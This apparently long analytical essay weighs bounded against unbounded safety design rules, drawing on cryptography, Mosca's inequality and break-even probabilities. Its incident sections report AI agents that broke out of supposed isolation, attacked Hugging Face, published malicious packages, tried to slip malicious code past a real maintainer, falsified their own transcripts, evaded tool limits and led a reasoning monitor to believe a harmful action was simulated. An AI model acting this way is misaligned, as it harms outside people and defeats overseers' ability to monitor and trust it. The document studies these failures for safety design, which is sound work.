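Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) begins its argument about misaligned models with an inability claim, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (roughly, abilities to do harm unnoticed). It then argues that hidden misalignment is unlikely and that Anthropic's safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. The limitations it lists include that the models may have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes, and that abilities may change suddenly as models grow.

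In October, three METR researchers reviewed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from these models had been low in July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. The middle version of the design rule forbids relying on this kind of capability limit as a first line of defence. The reviewers also called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

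The METR researchers took nearly the same position as the doubting reviewer, since they thought the models were probably safe but that Anthropic hadn't shown it. METR (2026) had taken this position in May on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. It thought Anthropic's evidence didn't establish that the model was unable to automate research and development in any important field. But it agreed with the conclusion, because evidence from after the model's release, including METR's own evaluations, supported it. The doubts about Anthropic's argument were justified even though the assumed limit held.

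An inability argument covers only the models that exist when it is made, so developers have to make a new one for each generation. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) accepted that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 was low, partly because of the model's limited abilities. By November 2026 the margin looked smaller for at least one kind of ability. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already passed the early-warning threshold for automated research. METR had unusually good access to Anthropic's private data and still couldn't say with confidence whether the models had passed the threshold. This is good evidence for the premise that designers can't be sure of an upper bound on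 a model's abilities, at least near the limit of what current tests can measure.

### Systems that were less isolated than their designers thought

In July 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents (models that work through long tasks by themselves). OpenAI intended to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found one another through a shared software repository that its makers had not specifically designed to keep users apart. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. The break-in went on for days.

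The isolation failed, and so did the assumption that measuring one agent would show what the group could do. METR found that the agents together reached milestones that none of them could have reached alone, so OpenAI would have underestimated the group even if it had measured a single agent perfectly. Some agents put their own tasks at risk by running experiments to gather information for the others.

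The agents were also badly mistaken about their situation. OpenAI had accidentally given many of them impossible tasks, so they looked for a way to cheat. They soon had answers that would have earned a passing score, but they believed that the scoring program would read their transcripts and disqualify them. OpenAI had apparently never built such a check. METR concluded that they broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked, which they didn't need to know. Inability arguments usually assume that a system with less knowledge will do less harm, but these agents might have left Hugging Face alone if they had known more about the scoring.

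Anthropic had a similar problem in tests that an outside partner built. The instructions said Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic counts four incidents, involving seven runs, in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. One model downloaded a company's user data in bulk and deleted records. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database.

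The models needed no special intelligence to get past this isolation, because the connection was open from the start. Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have happened if the partner's test environments had been cut off as intended. That supports using sealed computers for models of this ability. The incidents also show how easily people can wrongly believe that a computer is sealed.

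### Models that did not respect limits

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, deliberately gave models internet access when it tested how well they could attack a simulated network. It also switched off the developers' filters against hacking, as it usually did in such tests. AISI had judged this acceptable for earlier models, and UK AISI's *Incident Report* acknowledges that the institute did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. AISI also hadn't told the models to leave real people alone, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction.

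In 10 of 122 runs, models took action against real people or organisations. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and to deceive its maintainer. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. But AISI described the margin between failure and success as narrow in several cases, because the failures depended on human vigilance, which might not stop a more capable agent.

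AISI knew that the models were skilled at hacking, since it was measuring that skill, and that they could reach the internet, but its assumption about what they would choose to do was wrong. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) concludes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. Anthropic, by contrast, concluded from its own incidents that Claude should behave well even when other layers of defence fail. The two lessons are compatible if designers plan each defence as though the other had failed, much as Yudkowsky recommends in his two-stage procedure.

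The assumption about motives was more pessimistic than anything AISI could have learned by asking the model. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the worst case in a simulation. They started just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary of earlier work that the model relied on, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With about four of these, Mythos 5 would usually say, if asked, that the attack was out of bounds and would harm somebody, but it still attacked in every sample even with all 16. When the researchers also inserted a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

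Järviniemi and colleagues tested seven models, and six of them often attacked in situations where the models said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The exception was a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, but the researchers suspected that it behaved well partly because it recognised that it was being tested. A developer who sees a model behave well in a trial can't easily tell whether it did so because it recognised the test.

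Claude also got around smaller restrictions. Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) that its models had submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or a fee, and evaded limits on their own web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Most of the cases contradicted the assumption that a model would stop when it met a restriction. Anthropic said the real-world impact was minimal and these actions were much less serious than the earlier incidents.

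Anthropic checked afterwards whether its monitors, which are also AI systems, would have caught the incidents in its own tests. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the reasoning persuaded it that everything was happening in a simulation. Other monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught the same behaviour. The miss is close to the scenario in the old dispute about gatekeepers, since an AI's text would have got past an overseer. But the overseer was another AI, and there is no evidence that Mythos 5 was writing for it.

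### From particular failures to every limit

These incidents are some of the history that the LessWrong participant found missing. Within a few months of one another in 2026, three competent organisations misjudged specific limits they relied on. Anyone who now claims to be 99.99999% sure that a test environment would contain the next model would have to explain why these cases don't count as evidence against that.

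These incidents are much weaker evidence that every limit fails at some level of intelligence. The models got out through connections that were already open and a repository that was never meant to separate its users. This shows that the systems were set up carelessly, but it provides hardly any evidence about well-built barriers. To support the general claim, the incidents would have to include well-built barriers that stopped weaker models and failed against stronger ones, for a reason that would also apply to better barriers.

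The comparison between models doesn't show a steady trend towards danger. When Anthropic recreated the conditions of its incidents in a simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what they would do in reality. If the drop is real, it counts against a simple version of the claim about motives, in which each new generation should be harder to keep within bounds.

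Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports on a search through the company's recent internal tests of unreleased models. In tests run inside its own sandbox tooling (software that walls a program off from other systems), the company found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach outside resources. Models did exploit various mistakes in how staff had configured the sandboxes, but they didn't compromise any outside system. This is real evidence that the barrier works, since some of the models were apparently looking for gaps.

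AISI's sandbox also held, in that no agent reached the institute's other systems. But AISI reports that no agent tried to break out, so the result tells us very little about how strong the sandbox is.

### Which cases become public

Participants in the LessWrong discussion had already noticed that in computer security, nobody remarks when a large company isn't attacked. One of them thought this bias also distorts the reputations of people who warn of dangers, because others remember their correct predictions and forget the rest. This participant suggested testing each proposed danger on simple AI systems and then on realistic ones, and giving less credit to people whose proposed dangers kept disappearing in the realistic tests.

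Companies also have reasons to keep failures quiet, and they control much of the evidence. Anthropic had the right to veto the October review of its risk report, although METR says Anthropic removed nothing. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR also admits that, while writing about the attack on Hugging Face, it kept in mind that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outside investigators, but it stands by its conclusions.

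Companies miss some failures of their own AI systems. One of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January 2026, but the company didn't find it until August, after an earlier search had missed the relevant transcripts. OpenAI's agents had also learned to falsify parts of their own records. METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. There were so many long transcripts that METR had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which it described as often unreliable.

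The apparent failure rate depends on which runs are counted. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. The rate in AISI's tests was about one in 12, but the two figures aren't comparable because AISI gave every run an open connection, while many of the runs Anthropic counted may never have had one. Anthropic later widened its search to 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found nothing else as serious. That is reassuring about its models' ordinary work, but it doesn't show how they behave when a barrier fails.

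METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have the worst ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers, as The Decoder reported after the attack on Hugging Face. METR had already documented dozens of incidents in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A log of incidents alone would not give a rate, because it would leave out the runs in which nothing went wrong. AISI did publish its total number of runs. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 had 9 bad runs out of 43, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had 1 out of 35. AISI found no unsanctioned action in the remaining 44 runs, which involved five other models with the same open connection.

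## How capable a system the design must withstand

Anthropic built its sandboxes to hold the models it had in 2026, while designers who apply the Omni Test have to imagine an AI that knows every fact and can bring about any outcome. Most engineers design for a system between these two levels of ability, so anyone who adopts the design rule still has to decide how capable an AI to assume.

Let c be the capability of the system, and let b be a capability bound, the highest level that the designers undertake to withstand. The rule then has two forms:

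An unbounded rule requires the design to stay safe for every value of c, while a bounded rule requires this only for values up to b.

Designers who follow the bounded rule must show that the design holds for capabilities up to b, which they can often test or prove. They must also defend a forecast that the system won't exceed b while people rely on the design. The unbounded rule is attractive because it requires no such forecast, but very few designs satisfy it.

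### Codes that survive unlimited computing

The one-time pad satisfies it, at least against an attacker whose only advantage is computing power. The sender and receiver share a random key as long as the message, and the sender shifts each letter of the message by an amount that depends on the matching letter of the key. If an attacker intercepts six encrypted letters and tries all of the roughly 309 million six-letter keys, they will get every possible six-letter string exactly once. The list will include both ATTACK and RETIRE, with nothing to favour either. The mathematician Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that the attacker learns at most the length of the message, however much computing they do.

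Few people use one-time pads, because the key has to be as long as everything they will ever send. The sender must also deliver the key secretly in advance and never reuse any part of it. Sending a four-gigabyte film would mean first delivering four gigabytes of key.

Most codes in use have short keys. The standard cipher AES can use a 128-bit key, which allows about 3.4 × 10^38 keys. A computer that tested a billion billion keys per second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all. An attacker with unlimited computing power could try them all immediately, and if the message had more than a few dozen letters, usually only one key would produce readable text. Public-key encryption, which lets strangers start a private conversation over the internet, has the same weakness, because such an attacker could work out anybody's private key from their public one.

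Designers who followed the unbounded rule would therefore have to reject nearly all the encryption that protects websites, banks and phones. Cryptographers accept these codes anyway. They estimate how much computing an attack would take and choose keys long enough to leave a wide margin. Their estimates assume that nobody will find a much faster attack, though no one has proved this for any of these codes.

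Read literally, the Omni Test would rule out even the one-time pad, since an omniscient attacker already knows the key. The pad withstands unlimited computing but not unlimited knowledge, so a rule about unlimited ability is unclear until someone specifies which ability. Christiano (2015) raised a similar question on Arbital, where readers were voting on a claim about "arbitrarily powerful" agents. He asked whether the phrase included a very stupid search with an enormous amount of computing power, or whether the agent also had to be highly efficient. He thought only the second reading made sense if the claim was about what can physically exist, because any physical system probably has limited resources. On that reading, he called 99% confidence in the claim "clearly crazy".

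### When one subsystem outgrows another

The Paul who objected to the Omni Test in the comments on Arbital was almost certainly Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who commented there at about that time. Yudkowsky probably wrote the first reply to him.

Christiano argued that the value of preparing for one subsystem to outgrow the others "seems to depend on an empirical claim about the plausibility of big differentials", meaning large gaps in ability between subsystems. He anticipated the reply that if a large enough gap would make a design fail, nobody should trust the real gap to be small enough. He didn't find this reply compelling where designers can state which gap sizes are safe, and he expected the AI systems that design new AI systems to notice any large gap during normal operation.

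The reply proposes an AI that detects such a gap and then limits the stronger subsystem or suspends itself. This remedy also relies on a bound, here on how fast the stronger subsystem improves. Suppose subsystem B reliably reviews subsystem A's work as long as A solves no more than three times as many test problems per hour as B. The designers measure both once a week and suspend A if the ratio has reached 2.5. If A's speed increases by at most 20% in a week, the ratio can rise from just under 2.5 to just under 3 between measurements, and B's reviews remain reliable. If A's speed doubles in a week, the ratio can reach nearly 5 before the next measurement.

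The designers have replaced a bound on the size of the gap with a bound on how fast it grows. Measuring every hour makes the new bound safer, because A would have to improve by more than 20% within an hour to get past the check. That is much less likely than a 20% improvement at some point in a year, and this is the advantage of Yudkowsky's proposal. Designers still face Christiano's empirical question, because they have to decide how often to measure.

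The attack on Hugging Face counts somewhat against Christiano's expectation that large gaps would be noticed, because measuring the agents one at a time could not have revealed their combined ability. But Christiano was writing about normal operation, and OpenAI had not intended the agents to be in contact.

### Claims that physics and logic can refute

If a claim about what a sufficiently intelligent system could do leaves the level of intelligence unspecified, no finite series of tests can refute it, but a proof sometimes can. For example, the one-time pad refutes the claim that a sufficiently intelligent codebreaker could read any intercepted message. However intelligent the codebreaker is, the intercepted text doesn't contain the information needed to read it. The proof covers only the code, and the people who use it can still make mistakes. American codebreakers read parts of many Soviet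 messages from the 1940s because the makers of the pads had printed some pages twice.

In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) derived a limit of this kind from chaos, the rapid growth of small errors in some physical systems. He imagined a frictionless table with three round posts of radius R = 2 cm and a gap L of at least 5 cm between any two. The player launches the ball once and tries to keep it bouncing among the posts for as long as possible.

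If the ball's path is off by a small distance d, it hits the post at a slightly different point, where the surface faces a slightly different way. The angle of the surface differs by at least d/R, and the reflection doubles this. By the time the ball has travelled the distance L to the next post, the error has grown to at least 2L/R times d, or 5d. The same thing happens at every bounce:

> error after N bounces ≥ 5^N × initial error

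A player accurate to a tenth of a millimetre loses track of the ball after four bounces, when the error exceeds 6 cm. A player accurate to the width of an atom, about 10^-10 metres, is a million times more precise but can track the ball for only twelve bounces. By then the error has grown by a factor of about 244 million, to 2.4 cm, and a ball aimed at the centre of a post may miss it.

Heninger treats the width of an atom as the best accuracy that physics allows. Quantum mechanics probably permits better for a ball that heavy, but even a ten-millionfold improvement would add only ten bounces. To plan thirty bounces, the player would need to know the ball's starting position to within about 2 × 10^-23 metres, a distance tens of millions of times smaller than a proton. We can therefore conclude, without testing any players, that the claim that a sufficiently intelligent player could do this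 is false.

AI Impacts, the research group that published this work, argues more generally that chaos sets a low limit on how well any intelligence can predict some things. It adds that people can often still predict a chaotic system's statistics, though not its exact behavior.

It is often possible to control a process without being able to predict it. If the player could measure the ball after each bounce and nudge it back to within a tenth of a millimetre of the intended path, the error at the next post would be about half a millimetre and would never build up. Professional pinball players also avoid the problem by catching the ball with the flippers, then aiming it at ramps where they know what it will do.

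If tiny uncertainties in a gatekeeper's brain grow in the same way, an AI could not write out its side of a two-hour conversation in advance and be sure of the effect. But it can read each answer before it sends the next message, like the player who corrects the ball after every bounce. Chaos would therefore give the gatekeeper some protection against a fixed script, but much less in a conversation where the AI can adjust.

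Logic can provide a firmer limit. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. If the checker has no bugs and its rules are consistent, no author can get it to accept a proof of a false statement, whatever the author's intelligence or motives. Users still have to make sure the statement means what they think it means. But they can use proofs from an AI without assuming any limit on its mathematical ability, so at least one safety measure comes close to satisfying the unbounded rule. This measure works only for questions whose answers a simple program can check.

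### A bound that regulators write down

For most hazards nobody has a proof of this kind, so regulators have to choose a level. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires the guards at nuclear power plants to be able to defeat a specified set of attackers, called the design basis threat. The public regulation describes well-trained attackers who are willing to die and who may strike in several teams at once and have help from an insider. They may have automatic weapons, explosives, and vehicle bombs on land or water, and may also attack the plant's computers. The Commission keeps the more specific details secret. It tests the guards with mock attacks at least once every three years.

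The bound deliberately leaves out some attackers. Under another regulation, plant operators don't have to design against attacks by an enemy of the United States, such as a foreign government. In 2007 the Commission also declined to add a deliberate airliner crash, because it considered preventing one the job of other parts of the government. It describes the design basis threat as what a private guard force can reasonably be expected to defend against. The bound therefore depends partly on a forecast of what attackers will do and partly on a decision about who should deal with the attacks it leaves out.

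The Commission has revised the bound several times. It added vehicle bombs in 1994, after two events in February 1993: a man drove through the gate of the Three Mile Island plant, and terrorists exploded a van under the World Trade Center. It strengthened the requirements again in 2003, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and in 2007 it wrote a revised description, which included attacks on computers, into its regulations.

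With a written bound, critics can point to a threat it omits and argue for adding it, as they did with airliners, and regulators can revise the bound when they learn of a new kind of attack. Nuclear regulators could learn from attacks on other targets, or from an intruder who did no serious damage, before anyone had destroyed a reactor. AI developers can learn from incidents in the same way as long as the first system to exceed the bound does limited harm, but Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that it will.

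### Quantum computers and a proved threshold

The threshold claim about quantum computers is unusual because it has been proved. RSA, a widely used public-key code, relies on a public number N that is the product of two secret primes. Anyone who finds the primes can work out the private key. N is often 2,048 bits long, or about 617 digits, and nobody knows how to factor such a number on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time.

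In 1994 Peter Shor showed how a quantum computer could factor a number by finding the length of a repeating cycle. To factor 15, for example, take successive powers of 7 and keep only the remainder after dividing by 15. The remainders are 7, 4, 13 and 1, and then they repeat, so the cycle has length 4. The second remainder, halfway through the cycle, is 4, and the numbers on either side of it, 3 and 5, are the factors of 15. Larger numbers take a little more arithmetic, and sometimes one has to start again with a different number in place of 7.

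For a 617-digit number the cycle is usually far too long for an ordinary computer to find by any known method. A quantum computer could find it in a number of steps that grows roughly as the cube of the number's length, so doubling the length would make the job about eight times longer. This gives a threshold claim with a definite condition:

> If somebody builds a quantum computer with enough reliable qubits, they can break RSA.

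If quantum mechanics is correct, the claim that a large enough quantum computer could factor a 2,048-bit number is true whether or not anyone ever builds one. Researchers can also estimate how large it must be. In 2019, Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå calculated that 20 million imperfect qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits, could factor a number of that size in eight hours. In 2025, Gidney reduced the figure to less than a million, with a running time of under a week. These are upper estimates of what an attacker needs, and better methods cut the number of qubits by a factor of 20 in six years.

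The theory also shows which codes are in danger. For a cipher such as AES, the best known general quantum attack reduces the number of steps to roughly its square root, from 2^128 to 2^64 for a 128-bit key. Doubling the key length restores the margin. Designers therefore know that they must replace RSA but can keep AES with longer keys.

### How long there is to act

The proof does not show when anyone will build the machine. Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, warned that systems meant to keep long-term secrets have to change their codes well before then. An attacker can record encrypted messages today and wait for a machine that can read them. Mosca's inequality expresses the problem with three lengths of time. Let x be the number of years the information must stay secret, y the number of years needed to move to new codes, and z the number of years until the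 machine exists. There is a problem if

> x + y > z.

Suppose a hospital must keep its records secret for 10 years, needs 8 years to change its codes, and expects the machine in 15 years. Since 10 + 8 is more than 15, some records will become readable too early even if the hospital starts now. A record sent with the old code at the end of year 8 must stay secret until year 18, but an attacker who copied it can read it in year 15. The same problem affects everything sent with the old code after year 5, so the hospital could avoid it by finishing the change in 5 years.

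The hospital can decide x and estimate y from experience, but it has to forecast z. A strict worst-case designer would set z to zero, since somebody might already have the machine in secret. Every organisation with a secret would then have a problem, and the inequality could no longer help anyone decide which systems to change first.

Mosca gave probabilities instead, estimating a one-in-seven chance that someone would be able to break 2,048-bit RSA by 2026 and a one-in-two chance by 2031. Nobody has publicly demonstrated this yet, as we would expect if the first estimate was right. If 2026 ends without such a machine, his figures imply a chance of about 42% that one will arrive by 2031, which is the 5/14 chance of it arriving between the two dates divided by the 6/7 chance of it not arriving by 2026.

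The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets cryptographic standards for federal agencies, has chosen dates for the change. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) set out the plan in October. NIST will deprecate RSA and elliptic-curve codes, which Shor's method also breaks, after 2030, so people may still use them but must accept some risk. *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that this date applies to every approved key length. NIST will disallow the vulnerable codes altogether after 2035, according to *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (EconoTimes, 2026).

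Federal agencies have less time for their most sensitive systems. *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker, 2026) puts the deadline at 2031. EconoTimes gives 2030 for the codes computers use to agree on a secret key, and 2031 for digital signatures. That order fits Mosca's reasoning, because an attacker who gets a quantum computer in 2040 can read messages recorded earlier but can't forge a login that took place in 2030.

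Relying on these dates means betting on when an attack will become possible. Anyone who uses RSA at the end of 2035 to send something that must stay secret for ten years is assuming that no attacker will have a quantum computer that can break RSA before the end of 2045.

### The replacement also has a limit

The main replacements for RSA and elliptic-curve codes depend on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the grid point closest to a given position seems very hard for an attacker who has only an awkward description of the grid. Nobody has proved that it is hard, but cryptographers believe it is, even for a quantum computer, because many experts have looked for a fast method and failed.

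On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers of results that an internal Claude model had found about lattice codes. Three support the security of certain lattice systems. The other describes an attack, a quantum algorithm that solves some problems about specially structured lattices in quasi-polynomial time. The number of steps in a quasi-polynomial algorithm grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size n but much more slowly than an exponential. For example, when n is 256, the quasi-polynomial n^(log₂ n) equals 2^64, whereas the exponential 2^n equals 2^256.

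The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found in its initial assessment that the attack doesn't break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the two main lattice standards in the United States. It expected the attack to improve and still advised organisations to keep changing their codes. NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it "remains confident in the security of our post-quantum cryptography standards". It also told organisations to speed up the change and asked cryptographers to re-evaluate their projections now that AI provides more capable analysis tools.

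Organisations that follow this advice are replacing one limit-dependent measure with another. They no longer assume that nobody will build a large quantum computer, but they rely more on the assumption that nobody will find a fast attack on these lattices. The exchange is sensible because a proved attack on RSA needs only a large enough quantum computer, while no comparable attack on the new standards is known. But the second assumption also depends on what attackers will be able to discover, and AI systems now contribute to such discoveries.

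Some systems use a hybrid of an old code and a new one, so that an attacker has to break both. At present this protects well against an undiscovered flaw in the lattice code, because an attacker who found one would still have to break the elliptic curve. It would help much less if somebody extended the new attack to the standards, because that attack runs on a quantum computer, and a large enough quantum computer would break the elliptic curve too.

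In early December, the National Security Agency also urged a faster move to quantum-resistant encryption. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reported that officials saw no immediate threat, and concluded that readiness now depends more on agility than on faith in any one algorithm. An agile system lets its operators replace an algorithm quickly when confidence in it falls. This reduces y in Mosca's inequality, so an organisation can tolerate a worse forecast of z. Agility can't reduce y to zero or protect messages that attackers have already recorded.

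So designers who choose a bound bring back part of the forecast that the design rule was supposed to remove. They have to judge which levels of attacker capability are unlikely enough to leave out, and revise that judgement when the evidence changes, even though they don't have to predict that an attacker will reach a certain level by a certain date. Defenders can be right that the unbounded rule needs no forecast, but almost nobody could build useful systems under it. Once they accept AES or a proof checker that has had only finite testing, they are using a bound, and critics may ask why they chose that one.

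### What Shor supplied and AI threshold claims lack

Shor's result gives cryptographers a procedure that anyone can check and a way to measure a machine's capability without breaking RSA. Engineers can count the machine's qubits and measure how often they fail. A larger machine with equally reliable qubits can run every program that a smaller one can, so added size never makes factoring harder. Cryptographers can therefore tell from a machine's size whether it threatens RSA before anyone tries to break it.

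People who make threshold claims about AI usually can't write down the messages that would persuade a gatekeeper, and if they could, the gatekeeper could read them in advance and prepare. They have test scores, but no theory that connects a score to success against a particular person. They also can't be sure that a more capable system will always be more dangerous, since a newer model may have better aims as well as better skills.

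In *Sufficiently advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) called an AI sufficiently advanced if it is intelligent enough that people need to start thinking about the difficulty under discussion. He made this threshold more definite for the off-switch, suggesting that we probably don't need to worry about an AI resisting until it knows that it has an off-switch and that pressing it would prevent the AI from achieving its other goals. This is much better than an unexplained "sufficiently", because researchers can test for both pieces of knowledge without waiting for the AI to resist.

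This knowledge is roughly a necessary condition for the problem, because an AI without it has no reason to protect its off-switch. It isn't a sufficient condition, because an AI may know both facts and have no wish to resist, or no means of doing so. Current language models can explain both facts when asked, and people still disagree about what the models would do. Shor's threshold is different because a large enough quantum computer gives its owner the means to break RSA, and the only remaining question is whether the owner wants to.

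The missing theory makes it much harder to apply Mosca's reasoning to AI. Suppose a developer needs a year to replace a sandbox with a stronger one. To start early enough, the developer has to know roughly what ability would defeat the present sandbox and estimate when models will have it. Cryptographers have a good estimate of the machine that would break RSA and are uncertain mainly about when someone will build it. The developer has to guess both the ability and the date, and an error in either could mean starting too late.

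## What the rule costs, and when it needs a probability

Developers don't need to guess when a model will exceed a limit if another design doesn't depend on that limit and is no worse in any way. They should choose that design, however unlikely a model is to exceed the limit.

The password hash comes close to this. In an example on Arbital, a builder who keeps a plain-text password inside a fortress insists that nobody can get in to read it. A cryptographer replies that you don't ask whether anyone can, "you just do the damn hash". Hashing takes a few lines of code and means the system can no longer remind users of forgotten passwords. The two could agree to use the hash without agreeing on whether the fortress is secure.

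In a case like this, defenders of the design rule are right that their advice is not a forecast. But they still have to know that the better design requires no trade-off, and often it does. The developers of OpenBSD, an operating system built for security, treat every bug that crashes it, however exotic, as a security flaw. That is plainly sensible for a bug they have found and can fix in an hour, but finding all such bugs may take years that they could have used for other work.

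### The break-even probability

Suppose a robust design, one that doesn't depend on the limit, costs C more than a limit-dependent design. Let p be the probability that the system exceeds the limit, L the loss if the limit-dependent design then fails, and q the probability that the robust design fails if the system exceeds the limit. Assume for simplicity that the limit-dependent design always fails beyond the limit and that neither design fails within it.

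| | Limit-dependent design | Robust design |
|---|---|---|
| System stays within the limit | no loss | C |
| System exceeds the limit | L | C, plus a chance q of losing L |

On average the limit-dependent design loses pL and the robust design loses C + pqL. The robust design is therefore better when

> p(1 − q)L > C,

and the break-even probability, at which the two are equally good, is C/((1 − q)L).

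If C is 2, L is 1,000 and q is 0.5, the break-even probability is 2/500, or 0.004, so the robust design is worth its cost if the system has more than a 0.4% chance of exceeding the limit. If q is 0.99, the break-even probability rises to 0.2. If q is above 0.998, the robust design isn't worth its cost even when the system is certain to exceed the limit.

Doubt about the robust design matters as much as doubt about the limit, because the extra money is useful only if the system exceeds the limit *and* the robust design then works. The formula multiplies the chances of these two events. If new evidence raises p from 1% to 2% and other evidence raises q, the chance that the robust design fails, from 50% to 75%, the expected benefit doesn't change. A threshold claim bears only on p, so showing that a sufficiently intelligent AI would probably escape from a sealed computer isn't enough to show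 that developers should pay for the alternative.

The failure rate q is easy to underestimate because it applies to the worst conditions. Suppose a robust design fails in 0.5% of all cases. If p is 1%, and every failure happens when the system exceeds the limit, then q is 50%. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines the related question of whether different safety techniques fail independently or share failures. One of these techniques is training a model on human judgements of its outputs. Such training would do little to make up for a weak gatekeeper if the system could deceive both the people who judge it and the people who guard it.

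Yudkowsky's preferred first line of defence is an AI that does not want to hurt people, so for him q is the chance that an AI has bad aims despite its developers' efforts. Nobody has a good estimate of q. METR's reviewers presumably would not have put it near zero, since they attributed little of the low risk to Anthropic's alignment training.

A robust design may also have new ways of failing while the limit still holds, as the Enigma machine did after its makers added a reflector. Let r be the chance of such a failure, and suppose it causes the same loss, L. Even if the design costs nothing to build, it is better only if p(1 − q) is greater than (1 − p)r. With q at 0.5 and r at 1%, p has to be above about 2%. Claiming that a robust design has no downside therefore requires some evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use.

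Designers can often choose without an exact value for p, since they only need to know whether it is above the break-even probability. If they think p is between 1% and 30%, and the break-even probability is 0.4%, they should choose the robust design and needn't argue further about p. If the break-even probability is 20%, p could be above or below it, so they need a better forecast.

### Two ways of failing

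A commenter on Arbital's page *AI safety mindset*, probably Christiano, wrote that people who recommend a security mindset often make an implicit claim about how the burden of extra work compares with the harm from attacks. The commenter also thought that the extra work displaces different things in AI than in ordinary security.

Some approaches to controlling AI had problems that seemed serious enough to rule them out. For example, some would work only if AI development took an unlikely course, and others would make AI systems a hundred times as expensive to run. Other approaches had flaws that mainly troubled people with a security mindset. The commenter worked on the first kind of problem, while researchers at MIRI worked mostly on the second. On this view, either kind could lead to failure, and time spent on one is taken from the other.

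Suppose there is a 40% chance that a project fails because its method is too expensive for anyone to use, and an independent 10% chance that it fails because the system exceeds some limit. The total risk is 46%. Spending a year to halve the first risk would lower the total to 28%, while spending that year to remove the second would lower it only to 40%. A team that always fixed whatever a security expert found most alarming would choose the worse option.

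This changes the formula in a way that matters a great deal to the argument. People often defend the design rule by pointing out that L is enormous, perhaps the death of everyone, so that almost any p is above the break-even point. That works when C is an amount of money. But suppose the robust design adds a probability c of the same catastrophe by another route. The cost is then cL, and L cancels:

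> the robust design is better when p > c/(1 − q).

If c is 5% and q is 50%, the system must have more than a 10% chance of exceeding the limit, no matter how bad the catastrophe would be.

The commenter wrote that someone who wants to prioritize Y would have to argue either that we are doomed unless we deal with it, or that it is more likely than X or easier to fix. The commenter thought nobody had really made such an argument, and that the attempts mostly relied on implausible claims about future progress, especially very fast progress. Yudkowsky didn't want programmers to have to guess how fast an AI might improve, but the commenter's objection implies that somebody has to, because the answer affects which problem to work on.

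On the same page, Yudkowsky makes a claim that would meet the commenter's demand. He writes that projects such as space probes sometimes fail even when engineers build them to the strictest standards, but would have "no chance at all" of working the first time under laxer ones. If this holds for advanced AI, p is close to 1 and the extra work is clearly worthwhile. But this is a strong forecast. His admission that projects sometimes fail under the strictest standards also means that q is above zero.

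Elsewhere he does consider cost. He writes that putting an AI in a concrete bunker laced with explosives "may or may not be" a sensible and cost-effective fallback. In MIRI's second dialogue on the security mindset, Coral tells Amber that a company building a secure operating system needs three experienced security professionals working full-time with high authority, one of them a cofounder. To follow this advice, most companies would have to give up something else they wanted.

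The commenter planned to be fairly unconservative at first and to adopt more of the security mindset once researchers knew which approaches might work at all. They guessed that this would have suited the early days of cryptography, when people first had to find practical ways to communicate in secret. The plan is reasonable as long as people can change course after a mistake, as early cryptographers could when somebody broke a code. Yudkowsky doubts that people will be able to do this with the first powerful AI.

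### Whether there is time to spare

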